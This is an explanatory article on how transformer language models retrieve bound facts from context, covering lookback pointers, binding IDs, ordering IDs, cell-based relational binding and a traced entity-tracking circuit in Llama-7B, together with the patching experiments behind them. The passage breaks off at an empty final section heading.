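# How language models retrieve bound facts: pointers back to the source versus copying attributes forward

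## Two ways a transformer can connect a question to an earlier fact

A language model takes a text, split into short pieces called tokens, and predicts the next token. Much of the information it needs comes from its training data, but some appears only in the text. For example, a story might say that Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. To answer a later question about the bottle, the model must keep beer tied to Bob and the bottle, and coffee tied to Carla and the cup, across the words in between.

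In psychology, the binding problem is the question of how a person recognises that a feature belongs to one object and not to the object beside it. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied the same problem in language models, where it arises whenever a text involves two or more things of the same kind. A fact from training, such as the city where the Colosseum stands, can be stored in the model's weights, which stay the same for every text. But a fact like "Bob has the beer" is true only in one story, so the link between Bob and the beer must be stored in the activations, the numbers that the model computes afresh for each input.

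Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithms a trained network runs, study what form this link takes. The model could copy the drink itself forward to later tokens, so that it is already available when a question comes. Or it could carry forward only a reference and use it to fetch the drink from its original place when needed, like a pointer in a computer program, which stores the location of a value rather than the value itself.

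The story of Bob and Carla comes from *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025). In that version, the two work in a busy restaurant, the containers are opaque, and the question is what one of them believes a container holds. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the model has to produce the name of the drink from the colon, which is the last token.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

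Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer keeps a vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. If $r_t^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at position $t$ before layer $\ell$, then

$$r_t^{(\ell+1)} = r_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}.$$

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) term depends only on position $t$. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) stress in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that attention is the only module that brings in information from other positions, so any information about beer at the final colon must have arrived through attention.

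The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Layers can write to different subspaces of it without disturbing each other, and what a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. So the vector at the word "beer" can hold the word's meaning in one subspace and a mark such as "first drink in the story" in another.

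An attention layer consists of many heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies residual streams by its own learned matrices to get a query $q_t = W_Q r_t$ at the position that reads, and a key $k_s = W_K r_s$ and a value $v_s = W_V r_s$ at every position $s$ that it can read from. The weight that position $t$ gives to position $s$ is

$$\alpha_{t\to s} = \frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{s'\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_{s'}/\sqrt{d_k})},$$

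where $d_k$ is the number of dimensions of a key. This conversion of scores into positive weights that sum to 1 is the softmax. The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds it to the residual stream at $t$. Queries and keys determine where the head reads, while values determine what it brings back, and Elhage and colleagues point out that the two are completely separable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes attention in the same spirit as a content-addressable memory, in which the weights express how well each address matches a request.

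The sum in the formula runs only over $s' \le t$, so a position can read only from itself and earlier positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, enforces this by setting the scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. The vector at "beer" is therefore the same whatever question follows. Layers also run in order, so a head in layer 40 can use what lower layers wrote at "beer", but not what layer 50 will write there.

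### Copying forward and looking back

Call the token where the story states the drink the source position, and the final colon the querying position. Copying forward would run like this:

1. At "beer", the lower layers combine the drink with some mark of its owner.
2. While the model processes later tokens, attention heads copy the drink and the mark into their residual streams. Because the question is still unknown, they have to do the same for Carla's coffee.
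3. The question names Bob, and this selects beer from among the drinks already at hand.
4. The upper layers turn the selected drink into the output, with no return to the source position.

The alternative is the lookback, a name that Prakash and colleagues gave to it:

1. The model forms a reference early on, for instance a mark that Bob is the first person in the story and Carla the second.
2. A copy of Bob's reference goes to the word "beer". This copy is the address. The drink, which sits beside it in the same residual stream, is the payload.
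3. When the question names Bob, another copy of his reference goes to the final colon. This copy is the pointer.
4. A head at the colon forms its query from the pointer. The address at "beer" yields a key that matches, so the head attends there and brings back the payload. To do this is to dereference the pointer.

The pointer and the address can differ, as long as their dot product is high after the head multiplies one by $W_Q$ and the other by $W_K$. The reference can also be a shared tag instead of a position in an order. Feng and Steinhardt found that models mark an entity and its attribute with such a tag, which they call a binding ID.

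Training might produce lookbacks because, as Prakash and colleagues argue, a model processes a story without knowing what comes next. Labelling the drinks with addresses takes less computation than working out an answer to every question that might follow. Copying forward also requires space at a later position for every drink that could still matter, and Elhage and colleagues expect space in the residual stream to be in very high demand. A lookback, however, uses up layers, because the pointer has to be in place at the colon before the head that dereferences it can do anything. With two people and two drinks, neither requirement looks prohibitive, so we can't tell from these considerations what a given model does.

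Both designs involve copying, which makes them easy to confuse unless one separates the moments at which it happens.

| Moment | Copying forward | Lookback |
|---|---|---|
| The model processes the story | Both drinks go to later tokens | References go to the drinks' own tokens and serve as addresses |
| The model processes the question | The question selects a drink already at hand | A reference goes to the final colon and serves as the pointer |
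| The model fetches the answer | Nothing more has to come from the source position | The drink goes from its source position to the colon |

The bottom row matters most for interpreting the experiments. Both designs end with the drink in the residual stream at the colon. Any model that answers "beer" has "beer" there in its top layers, so finding it there is not evidence for either design. The designs differ in the preceding layers, where the colon already holds the drink if the model copies forward, but holds a reference and not yet the drink if it uses a lookback.

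A model can also process the question at one token and fetch the answer at another. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) gives an example from a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Attention heads in layers 15 to 21 resolved a pointer at a word in the user's prompt, and the model used the pointer later, at a colon that carried it in layers 23 to 29.

### A lookback in numbers

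Suppose keys and queries have only two dimensions and attention scores aren't divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The address at "beer" gives the key (1, 0), and the one at "coffee" gives (0, 1). The question is about Carla's cup, and the pointer at the colon gives the query (0, 4).

The score for beer is $0\cdot 1 + 4\cdot 0 = 0$, and for coffee $0\cdot 0 + 4\cdot 1 = 4$. Since $e^0 = 1$ and $e^4 \approx 54.6$, the softmax gives beer a weight of $1/55.6 \approx 0.018$ and coffee $54.6/55.6 \approx 0.982$. The colon therefore receives almost all of its information from coffee and very little from beer.

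If the pointer changes to (4, 0) and the story stays the same, the scores swap, beer gets the weight of 0.982, and the model answers "beer". The pointer contains no information about beer. Likewise, the original pointer (0, 4) would retrieve tea if tea replaced coffee at the address (0, 1).

The pointer's length matters as well as its direction. If the pointer were (0, 1) instead of (0, 4), the scores would be 0 and 1, the weights would be about 0.27 and 0.73, and the colon would receive a mixture of both drinks.

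If the two addresses are swapped while the pointer stays at (0, 4), the head retrieves beer. If the pointer is also changed to (4, 0), the head retrieves coffee as before, because pointer and address still match. An experimenter who alters a reference before the model has made its two copies may therefore see no effect, even though the model uses the reference.

In a model that copies forward, the colon's residual stream contains "coffee" by this stage, so changing the addresses would not affect the answer.

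### How researchers intervene on a model

In an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, researchers run a model on one prompt and save its activations, then run it on another prompt, overwrite a chosen activation with the saved one, and observe how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. If the prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" shows which parts of the model deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence shows where the model stores the language.

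The replacement can also cover only part of a vector. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the general method of converting the activation to new coordinates, swapping some of them, and converting back. Prakash and colleagues compute the new activation as $h_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{proj}}h_c + (I - W_{\text{proj}})h_o$, where $h_o$ comes from the original run, $h_c$ comes from the run on the other input, and $W_{\text{proj}}$ projects onto the subspace they want to replace.

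Interchange intervention accuracy measures how well the results of such swaps fit a hypothesis about which algorithm the model might follow. The researcher makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm and in the model, and counts how often the two give the same output. This is a stricter test than checking whether the model's answers are correct. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) contains a small network that gives the correct output on all four of its possible inputs but scores only 81.25 percent, because its output differs from the algorithm's in 6 of the 32 possible swaps.

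Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of the patched activation. Path patching, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced in a study of the small model GPT-2, replaces only what one component sends to another and holds the other attention heads at their original values. A researcher can therefore test claims about pointers and addresses by changing the input to a head's query while leaving its keys and values alone. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to arbitrary sets of paths and tried it on induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before in the text. The simple textbook account of these heads explained 28.2 percent of their effect in a two-layer model, and a looser version explained 48.6 percent, so both left more than half of the effect unexplained.

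In attention knockout, Geva and colleagues set the attention scores between two positions to minus infinity in a window of layers, so that no information passes directly between them there. When they blocked the last position from attending to the subject of a factual prompt in the middle and upper layers of GPT-2 and GPT-J, the probability of the predicted answer fell by up to 60 percent. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) adds that such experiments need controls that cut other connections in the same layers. For binding, a knockout can show that something has to travel from "beer" to the colon at a certain depth, but not whether it is the drink or a reference, because the knockout blocks both. A weak effect is also hard to interpret, since Heimersheim and Nanda warn that backup heads can take over when a researcher disrupts the usual ones.

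A linear probe is a small classifier, $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as the drink, from an activation $h$ without changing the model. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from $h$, but the model may not use it, as Belinkov cautioned in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). The problem is acute when a text describes two objects. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), the second object's colours were almost as easy to decode at the first object's token as the first object's own colours. The advantage for the correct colours was 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model, and it shrank to about zero within about 16 sentences of filler. The paper interprets this as evidence that the model re-reads the binding from its source when a question comes. The result fits that view, though a low score can also mean that the probe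 was too simple to decode the information.

### A test that separates the designs

Patching the querying position can distinguish copying forward from the lookback if the two stories are chosen so that the mechanisms predict different answers. Prakash and colleagues start from a story like the one above, in which Bob fills the bottle with beer, then Carla fills the cup with coffee. The question is about Carla and her cup, so the answer is coffee. The other story changes the drinks and reverses the order, so Carla fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with, say, water. The answer to the same question is now tea.

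The experimenter saves the residual stream at the final colon of the tea story, at one particular layer, and writes it over the residual stream at the final colon of the beer story. The rest of the beer story stays in place, including everything at its drinks' own positions. What the model then answers depends on what the colon held:

| Content of the colon at the patched layer | Answer after the patch |
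|---|---|
| The drink itself, "tea" | tea |
| A pointer to the drink that the story mentions first | beer |
| A reference to Carla or to the cup by name | coffee |
| Nothing yet that bears on the answer | coffee |

Beer is the informative answer because, without the patch, one run answers coffee and the other tea. A pointer explains the change. The pointer from the tea story leads to the first drink, and in the beer story the first drink is beer. Damage to the model would be unlikely to produce beer consistently.

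The test needs both new drinks and a new order. If the tea story had the same order as the beer story, its pointer would lead to the second drink, so the model would still answer coffee and the patch would appear to have no effect. If the stories had the same drinks and differed only in order, both runs would answer coffee without a patch, so an answer of coffee after the patch could mean either that the patch carried over a copied drink or that it had no effect.

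The outcome "coffee" is easy to misread. It can mean either that the colon holds nothing relevant at that layer or that it holds a different kind of reference, which points to Carla or her cup wherever they appear. Distinguishing these cases requires prompts in which every candidate mechanism leads to a different answer. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) uses such prompts.

Researchers repeat the patch at every layer. If the model copies forward, the answer should switch directly from coffee to tea as soon as the drink reaches the colon, without passing through beer. If the model uses a lookback, the patch should yield beer across a band of layers, then tea once the head has fetched the payload. Prakash and colleagues found the second pattern in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with beer in layers 34 to 52 and tea after layer 56.

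Even a clear band of "beer" answers leaves two questions open. The colon might hold both a pointer and a faint copy of the drink, and the answer would reflect only whichever had more influence. More importantly, the test shows that the colon held a reference, but not where the drink was stored. Suppose the model had copied "beer" to the full stop at the end of Bob's sentence, and the pointer led there. The patch at the colon would still give "beer", even though the model had copied the drink forward a short way. To rule this out, an experimenter also has to replace the residual stream at the source token, "beer", with that of another drink, freeze the story's other tokens so that they keep whatever they had already copied, and see whether the answer changes.

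## Binding IDs as shared tags on an entity and its attribute

Feng and Steinhardt ran a test of this kind in 2023, before the term "lookback" was in use. In their main task, CAPITALS, the model is given the facts that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and must output the city where one of them lives. Every name and country is a single token. The answer, Paris or Bangkok, is not in the text, so the model has to find the right country and then retrieve that country's capital from its weights. They studied two families of open models, Pythia and Meta's LLaMA, and most of their figures come from the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

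Their hypothesis is that the model adds a pair's binding ID to the content at both the person and the country. If $k$ numbers the pairs from 0, the activations at an entity $e$ and an attribute $a$ are roughly

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

The $f$ terms represent the content and the $b$ terms represent the ID. So "Alice" holds $f_E(\text{Alice}) + b_E(0)$, "France" holds $f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(0)$, and "Thailand" holds $f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(1)$. The vectors $b_E(0)$ and $b_A(0)$ can differ, as long as the model can match them. On this account, the tokens for Alice and France contain nothing about each other.

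### Replacing the person or the country

Suppose a second text puts Carol in the capital of Italy and Dan in the capital of Japan. The experimenters save the activations at "Italy" from every layer and write them over those at "France" in the first text. They keep the activations at the first text's other tokens fixed, so Bob's token, for example, retains any information it had received from "France". Then they ask the question.

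The model now favours Rome when asked about Alice and still favours Bangkok when asked about Bob. If Feng and Steinhardt instead replace the activations at "Alice" with those at "Carol", the model favours Paris when asked about Carol. If they make both replacements, it favours Rome when asked about Carol and gives roughly equal probabilities to all the candidates when asked about Alice. They call this property factorizability. In practice they also had to replace the token after the name, because it carried the name's binding information too.

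This rules out several kinds of copying. If the model had copied "France" to the full stop or to Bob's token and answered from there, the answer would have stayed Paris, because those tokens were frozen. If it had linked Alice to France by writing her name onto the country's token, the activations from "Italy" would have carried Carol's name, and nothing would have connected Italy to Alice.

In CAPITALS, the country's content couldn't have been copied to the person's token, because the name comes first and a token's activations can't depend on later tokens. Another task, SHAPES, reverses the order. The text says something like "The square is green" and the question asks for the green shape, so the content of "square" could have been copied forward to "green". If it had been, replacing the activations at "square" would leave the old shape at "green", and the model could still give the old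 answer. The researchers repeated the substitutions on this task and three others. The exception they point out is a task with biographies, where the attribute is a whole sentence and they replaced only its first token.

The experiment shows that the country comes from its source position and not from another token in the story, but it doesn't show when the model retrieves it from there. The model processes the entire question after the replacement, so it could copy both countries to the words before the person's name, then use the name to select one.

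### Moving activations to other positions

A model could also pair each person with the nearest country, without any tag. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt used the rotary position embeddings in Pythia and LLaMA. Each attention layer rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. The position isn't added to the residual stream, so an experimenter can change the apparent position of "Alice" by changing the angle, without editing the token's activations.

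They moved the two names one token at a time until the names had traded places. They found almost no change in the answers, which would have reversed if position did the binding. When they did the same with the countries, the probabilities shifted slightly towards whichever country stood later, no matter whom the question was about. They treat this as a bias towards recent tokens and correct for it by subtracting each country's median log probability. The accuracies below include this correction.

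So the model doesn't use the tokens' current positions to tell who lives where. It might still use their original order, because it computed the activations before the experimenters moved them and could already have encoded something like "first pair" in them.

### Re-pairing facts by vector addition

If the additive formula holds, one should be able to change a country's tag without touching the country. The IDs themselves are not observable, because every activation mixes them with content, but their differences are. Feng and Steinhardt average the activations at the second country over 500 texts, subtract the average at the first country, and get

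$$\Delta_A(1) = b_A(1) - b_A(0).$$

The particular countries and people cancel out in the averages. Then they add $\Delta_A(1)$ to the activations at "France" and subtract it from those at "Thailand". France now carries ID 1 and Thailand carries ID 0, so the model should output Bangkok as the city for Alice, whose ID is still 0. They can do the same to the names with $\Delta_E(1)$. The table measures accuracy against the original text, so a value near zero means that the model almost always gave the other person's city.

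| IDs swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries' | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names' | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Damage to the activations could also lower accuracy, but a second round of damage wouldn't restore it the way the two swaps in the last row do by cancelling each other. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or above. The averages contain no particular name, so the mark that ties France to Alice can't be a copy of "Alice".

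The model also uses the re-paired facts in further reasoning. In a harder task for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, the prompt adds that the person living in Paris likes tan, the one in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on, then asks for someone's favourite colour. The model answered correctly 73 and 79 percent of the time for the two people. Swapping the countries' IDs reduced accuracy to 25 and 28 percent, and swapping both sets of IDs restored it to 71 and 77 percent.

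Next they checked whether the tags are specific to one kind of sentence. Using three pairs in CAPITALS, they removed the differences between the IDs, which left accuracy near chance (0.33), and then put in difference vectors measured on CAPITALS itself or on other tasks. CAPITALS' own vectors restored accuracy to 0.88. Vectors from a task that lists both people before both countries gave 0.87, those from a task about favourite fruits 0.80, and those from SHAPES 0.71. Vectors from the biographies gave only 0.47, and random vectors gave 0.31. The 0.87 result is the most informative because it shows that the tag doesn't depend on the person and the country sharing a clause. Across the two model families, the interventions worked better in larger models, and every sufficiently large model used binding IDs.

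### A continuous space of tags

The IDs could be a fixed set of labels, one for each place in a list. To find out, Feng and Steinhardt gave the second pair the same ID as the first in LLaMA-13b, which brought accuracy down to about 50 percent. Then they shifted the pairs' IDs by combinations of the form

$$\eta\,\Delta(1) + \nu\,\Delta(2),$$

where $\Delta(1)$ and $\Delta(2)$ come from texts with three pairs. They held one pair's ID fixed and moved the other's over a grid of values for $\eta$ and $\nu$.

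The model's accuracy stayed low when the two IDs were close together and became high again when they were far apart. This held even for combinations that never occur in ordinary text, including some with negative coefficients. So the IDs behave like points in a continuous space, and how well the model can tell them apart depends on the distance between them. Attention would produce this pattern, because when two IDs are nearly the same, their keys get similar scores and the softmax divides the weight between them.

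Feng and Steinhardt could only speculate that some attention heads compare ID vectors. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, developed a way to look for such comparisons inside a head. They collect queries $q$ with keys $k$ that match them in one feature, and with keys that don't, while the other features stay the same, and compute

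$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{no match}].$$

The difference isolates the directions along which that feature makes a query and a key match. In a small attention head whose features were known in advance, swapping two keys' coordinates along all these directions moved the attention entirely from one token to the other. The same method then found low-dimensional subspaces for binding features in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. This supports the guess that attention heads match a tag in the query with a tag in the key.

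A successful swap of IDs shows that a network keeps a separable tag, but not how the network uses it. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". Swapping the mean ID vectors changed the answer to the other attribute in 100 percent of cases, both in a transformer and in a plain multilayer perceptron. The perceptron has no attention and receives the whole sequence as one long vector, so it has no queries and keys with which to look up the attribute.

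Li and Webb also found that the rate depended on the training data. It fell to 44 percent when each token appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute during training, and to 23 percent with a vocabulary of five tokens. They conclude that diverse data lead networks to learn abstract tags, whereas with little diversity a network can rely on patterns specific to particular tokens.

### Direct binding in a multiple-choice task

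Feng and Steinhardt report one task in which the model uses a different mechanism. The prompt lists two options, "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", then gives a film review and asks for the letter that fits it. Because the options come first, the model has to connect each letter with its word before reading the review that determines which pair it needs. LLaMA-30b couldn't do the task in this order, so Feng and Steinhardt switched to tulu-13b, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

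They took a second prompt with the letters swapped, "A: Negative" and "C: Positive", and copied activations from the ends of its lines into the first prompt. Copying the activations at "ative", the last piece of the word "Negative", and at the white space after it was enough to make the model swap the letters almost completely. Those tokens are the same in both prompts, and "Negative" is the first option in both. If the model relied on binding IDs, the activations there would hold the same word and the same ID in both prompts, so copying them would have no effect. Because copying them did have an effect, they must already have contained the letter.

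| Token | Under binding IDs | Under direct binding |
|---|---|---|
| The letter "C" | "C" and ID 0 | Nothing that the answer depends on |
| The end of "Negative" | "Negative" and ID 0 | "Negative" together with "C" |

This is closer to copying forward, because the letter is the attribute here, and the model copies it a short distance, to the option's token, before the review makes it necessary. When the model answers, it still has to fetch the letter from that token, but it no longer has to go back to where the text stated the letter.

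It's unclear why the model copies in this task. Having only two letters to carry forward doesn't explain it, since two countries would also be easy to carry forward. The change of model is also a confound, because tulu-13b is half the size of LLaMA-30b and has a different training history. The result does show that a transformer can solve a binding task without binding IDs, so success on such a task can't show which mechanism the model used.

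### The tags encode order

In all of these texts, the first pair gets one ID and the second pair another, which leaves open what the ID represents. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that it largely represents the order in which things appear. Their texts distribute seven objects over seven boxes. In one, Box Z holds the coffee, Box M the stone and Box H the map, and the prompt ends with "Box Z contains the". They took the activations at the box's letter in this last phrase from 1,000 texts and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, most clearly in layer 8, the boxes lined up along one such direction in their order of appearance. They call the order information encoded along this direction the ordering ID.

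To check that the model uses this direction, they edited the activation $x$ at "Z" as follows:

$$x^* = x + \alpha B^\top(Bx + \beta v).$$

$B$ projects onto the subspace, $v$ is a fixed step along the ordering direction, and $\beta$ is the number of steps. One step should turn the first box into the second and yield the stone, two steps should yield the map, and so on. For the text above, with a coat, a string, a watch and some meat in the remaining boxes, steps one to six gave stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. All are right except the third, which should have been the coat. We would expect such errors if each place in the order occupies a stretch of a continuous line, because a fixed step can then fall short of the next stretch or jump over it. On average over all the texts, an object's score peaked at about the number of steps that matched its place.

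The same direction appears in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B. It also appears in Float-7B, which Dai and colleagues describe as fine-tuned on code. The edits affected one of the objects about twice as strongly in Float-7B as in Llama2-7B. The researchers suggest that this may partly explain why such fine-tuning improves how well a model tracks entities.

Order and token position usually go together, so they separated the two:

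- They put filler of varying length, such as "I will find out that", before the list. This shifted every token's position but not the order, and the value along the direction had almost no correlation with the shift.
- They inserted a string of "ah, ah" after the first box, so that the second box's old position now held an interjection. One step along the direction still yielded the second object.

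This fits Feng and Steinhardt's results from moving activations. The tag records an item's rank among others of the same kind, and once the model has written it, moving the token doesn't change the tag.

Another control is harder to reconcile with the idea that these IDs are binding tags. Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that the objects and boxes were scattered around separately, with no object in any box. The ordering IDs of the first object and the first box still agreed nearly as well as before. The model seems to number objects and boxes whether or not they belong together. Matching the numbers is enough to answer correctly in a simple list, where the first object is in the first box.

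But pure counting can't be the whole explanation either. When the text put three objects in the first box and two in each of the next two, related objects and boxes still tended to lie closer together on the ordering direction than unrelated ones, even though the order of the objects no longer lined up with the order of the boxes.

The edits act on the question's own "Z", and their direction is the same for every text, so they contain nothing about stones or maps. If that token had already held a copy of "coffee", a shift in order would not have turned it into "stone", so its content in layer 8 is better described as a reference. Prakash and colleagues later found that ordering IDs serve as pointers in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, while *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines how retrieval by order alone fails as lists grow. Dai and colleagues looked only at tokens in the question, though, so their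 experiments don't show what the model stores beside each object in the story.

### A grid when each entity has several attributes

A single number is not enough as a tag when a text states more than one fact about each person. If Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, both cities would carry Sean's tag, and the tag alone wouldn't show which one he lives in.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, propose that the model uses two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation:

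| | Relation 1: comes from | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

Their texts have three entities with four relations each, in five domains such as cities, jobs and family members. GPT-4o-mini turned each list of facts into a short story to vary the sentence structure. The researchers took the activations at the attribute tokens in layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and fitted a linear regression to predict the two indices. They used random labels as a control. Two to five dimensions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. When plotted in the best two dimensions, the attributes formed a rough grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other.

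To test whether the model uses this grid, they moved an attribute's activation to 10,000 sampled points across the plane and recorded how strongly the model favoured that attribute as the answer. Berlin scored highest when its activation lay in the cell for entity 2 and relation 2, and its score declined smoothly with distance from that cell. Large disturbances within the plane made accuracy collapse, while disturbances in a random plane had little or no effect.

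A model could answer a direct question such as "Jose is now living in?" by looking for the same words in the story. The researchers therefore gave the model an example pair, Sean and Perm, and asked what goes with Jose. To answer, the model has to combine the relation index from "Perm" with the entity index from "Jose" and find the attribute in that cell.

They tested these steps one at a time. When the example is Sean and Phoenix, the answer for Jose is Austin, but raising the relation index at "Phoenix" from 1 to 2 should favour Berlin. Across the five domains, such shifts lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the predicted new one. Shifting the entity index at the name in the question, or either index at the last token, had the same kind of effect. The combined index at the last token thus acts like a pointer to a cell, and the index beside "Berlin" acts like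 that cell's address. A fairly small group of attention heads in the middle layers put the indices there. Disabling those heads reduced accuracy sharply, and much more than disabling random ones.

The relation index seems to be only partly a count. Dai and colleagues shuffled the facts about the second and third entities, so that Jose's current city might come before his birthplace, but kept the original indices. A decoder trained on one version still worked on the other, with an $R^2$ of around 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. Relations with similar meanings also lay close together. The index behaves more like a slot for "current city", set up with the first entity and reused for later ones, than like a record of which fact came second.

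The structure held up in 13 patterns that left out different cells of the grid, with an $R^2$ of about 0.95. The evidence for transfer between domains is less convincing. A decoder trained on one domain often did poorly on another, and the researchers improved its results by adding the mean difference between the two domains. But they computed this difference separately for each cell. Adding it moves each cell's average in one domain onto the same cell's average in the other, so some improvement is almost guaranteed. The researchers also found that these differences alone sometimes predicted the indices better than the activation they were meant to correct. The earlier transfer of binding IDs between tasks is better evidence, because there the model itself had to use the imported vectors.

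A model can also apparently attach the correct index to an attribute and then fail to use it when answering. In one test of Tulu-2-13B, a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, and the text then says that the person in Singapore is male and the one in Canada is female. When the facts went against the stereotype, the model gave the CEO's gender correctly about 56 percent of the time. Decoding the entity index from the activation at "female" identified the right person 94 percent of the time.

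All of these texts are synthetic, and the evidence from human writing is more limited. On Re-DocRED, a collection of documents with annotated relations, the decoder worked better on documents that resembled its training documents. Either the grid is less regular in ordinary prose, or it lies in directions that a decoder trained on other subject matter doesn't detect.

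## The entity-tracking circuit in Llama-7B

An early example of pointers between attention heads comes from GPT-2 small. In 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild* traced how this model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At the last token, some heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output, and others steer them away from John. The steering heads send a token signal, which contains the name "John", and a position signal, which indicates where John first appeared. The researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences and measured the model's score for Mary minus its score for John. The difference was roughly $2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$, where each $S$ is 1 if the signal still indicates John and −1 if it indicates Mary. Position therefore had more than twice the effect of the name. The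 paper calls this communication by pointers because the heads share the location of a piece of information instead of copying it, although in this case the pointer marks a location to avoid.

In Llama-7B, a pointer leads to the answer itself. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), which came a year before the lookback study with the same first author, examines how this model tracks what is in each box. To explain why fine-tuning on arithmetic makes a model better at this task, the researchers first had to find the circuit, the set of attention heads that performs it.

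### The task with seven boxes

Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes and ends with an unfinished sentence about one of them. For example, a prompt might begin "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and end with "Box F contains the". Every object is a single token, and no object moves between boxes. Llama-7B gave the right object in 66 percent of 500 prompts. Guessing among the seven objects would give 14 percent. Later studies look for circuits that handle changes in the boxes' contents.

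The researchers adapted a dataset in which the list used the same wording as the question, as in "Box F contains the apple". A model could answer by finding the question's words earlier in the text and repeating what came next, so the researchers put the object first.

The new order also limits how the model can bind the object to its box. Since "apple" now comes before its label, the residual stream at "apple" can't contain anything about Box F. A head at the end of the prompt therefore can't find the apple by attending to an object tagged with "F". Instead, the model could copy the apple forward to the "F" that follows it and retrieve it from there, or it could use something the apple and its label share, such as belonging to the first clause.

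### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

The researchers used path patching on 300 prompts. They paired each prompt with another that had random objects, labels and a random question, and patched one path at a time from it. If this greatly reduced the probability of the correct object, they added the path to the circuit. They began with the heads that directly affect the output, then looked for the heads that feed those, and repeated this until they had four groups:

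| Group | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, value fetchers | 40 | The last token, "the" | The correct object, "apple" | The output |
| B, position transmitters | 7 | The last token | The label "F" in the question | The queries of group A |
| C, position detectors | 20 | The label "F" in the question | The same label in the list | The values of group B |
| D, structure readers | 5 | The label "F" in the list | Its own clause | The values of group C |

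The "F" in the question first collects information from the "F" in the list. The position transmitters then carry this information to the last token, where it shapes the queries of the value fetchers. These queries make the value fetchers attend to "apple" and copy it to the last token. The model therefore retrieves the object from its source position rather than from the label beside it.

A separate attention-knockout experiment supports this route. Prakash and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to a chosen earlier token in every layer, then lifted the block layer by layer to see when accuracy recovered. Accuracy depended on attention to the question's label in the early layers and to the correct object in the later ones. Blocking attention to a randomly chosen token did not reduce accuracy.

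Path patching identified 90 heads. The researchers removed those that contributed less than 1 percent to the circuit's performance, which left the 72 in the table. Each of the 72 is a head at a particular token position, and a few heads appear in more than one group. To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over many prompts. The circuit still reached an accuracy of 0.66, the same as the full model, while random circuits of the same size scored 0.00. The MLPs were left intact, so the test covers how information moves between positions but not how the model transforms it at each one.

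The full model can use heads outside the 72-head circuit, even though the circuit is equally accurate. Removing the position transmitters lowered the circuit's accuracy to 0.02, but the full model's only to 0.23. Either the circuit lacks some heads that do the same job, or backup heads take over when the usual ones are missing. Removing the value fetchers lowered the full model's accuracy to 0.19, barely better than guessing. If the model also has a route that copies the apple forward without these heads, that route can't do much alone.

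The structure readers matter least. Without them, the full model still scored 0.58. This may be partly because 8 of the 20 position detectors are in layer 8 or below. The first structure readers are in layer 8, so those 8 detectors come too early to use their output.

### Learned masks and what the heads carry

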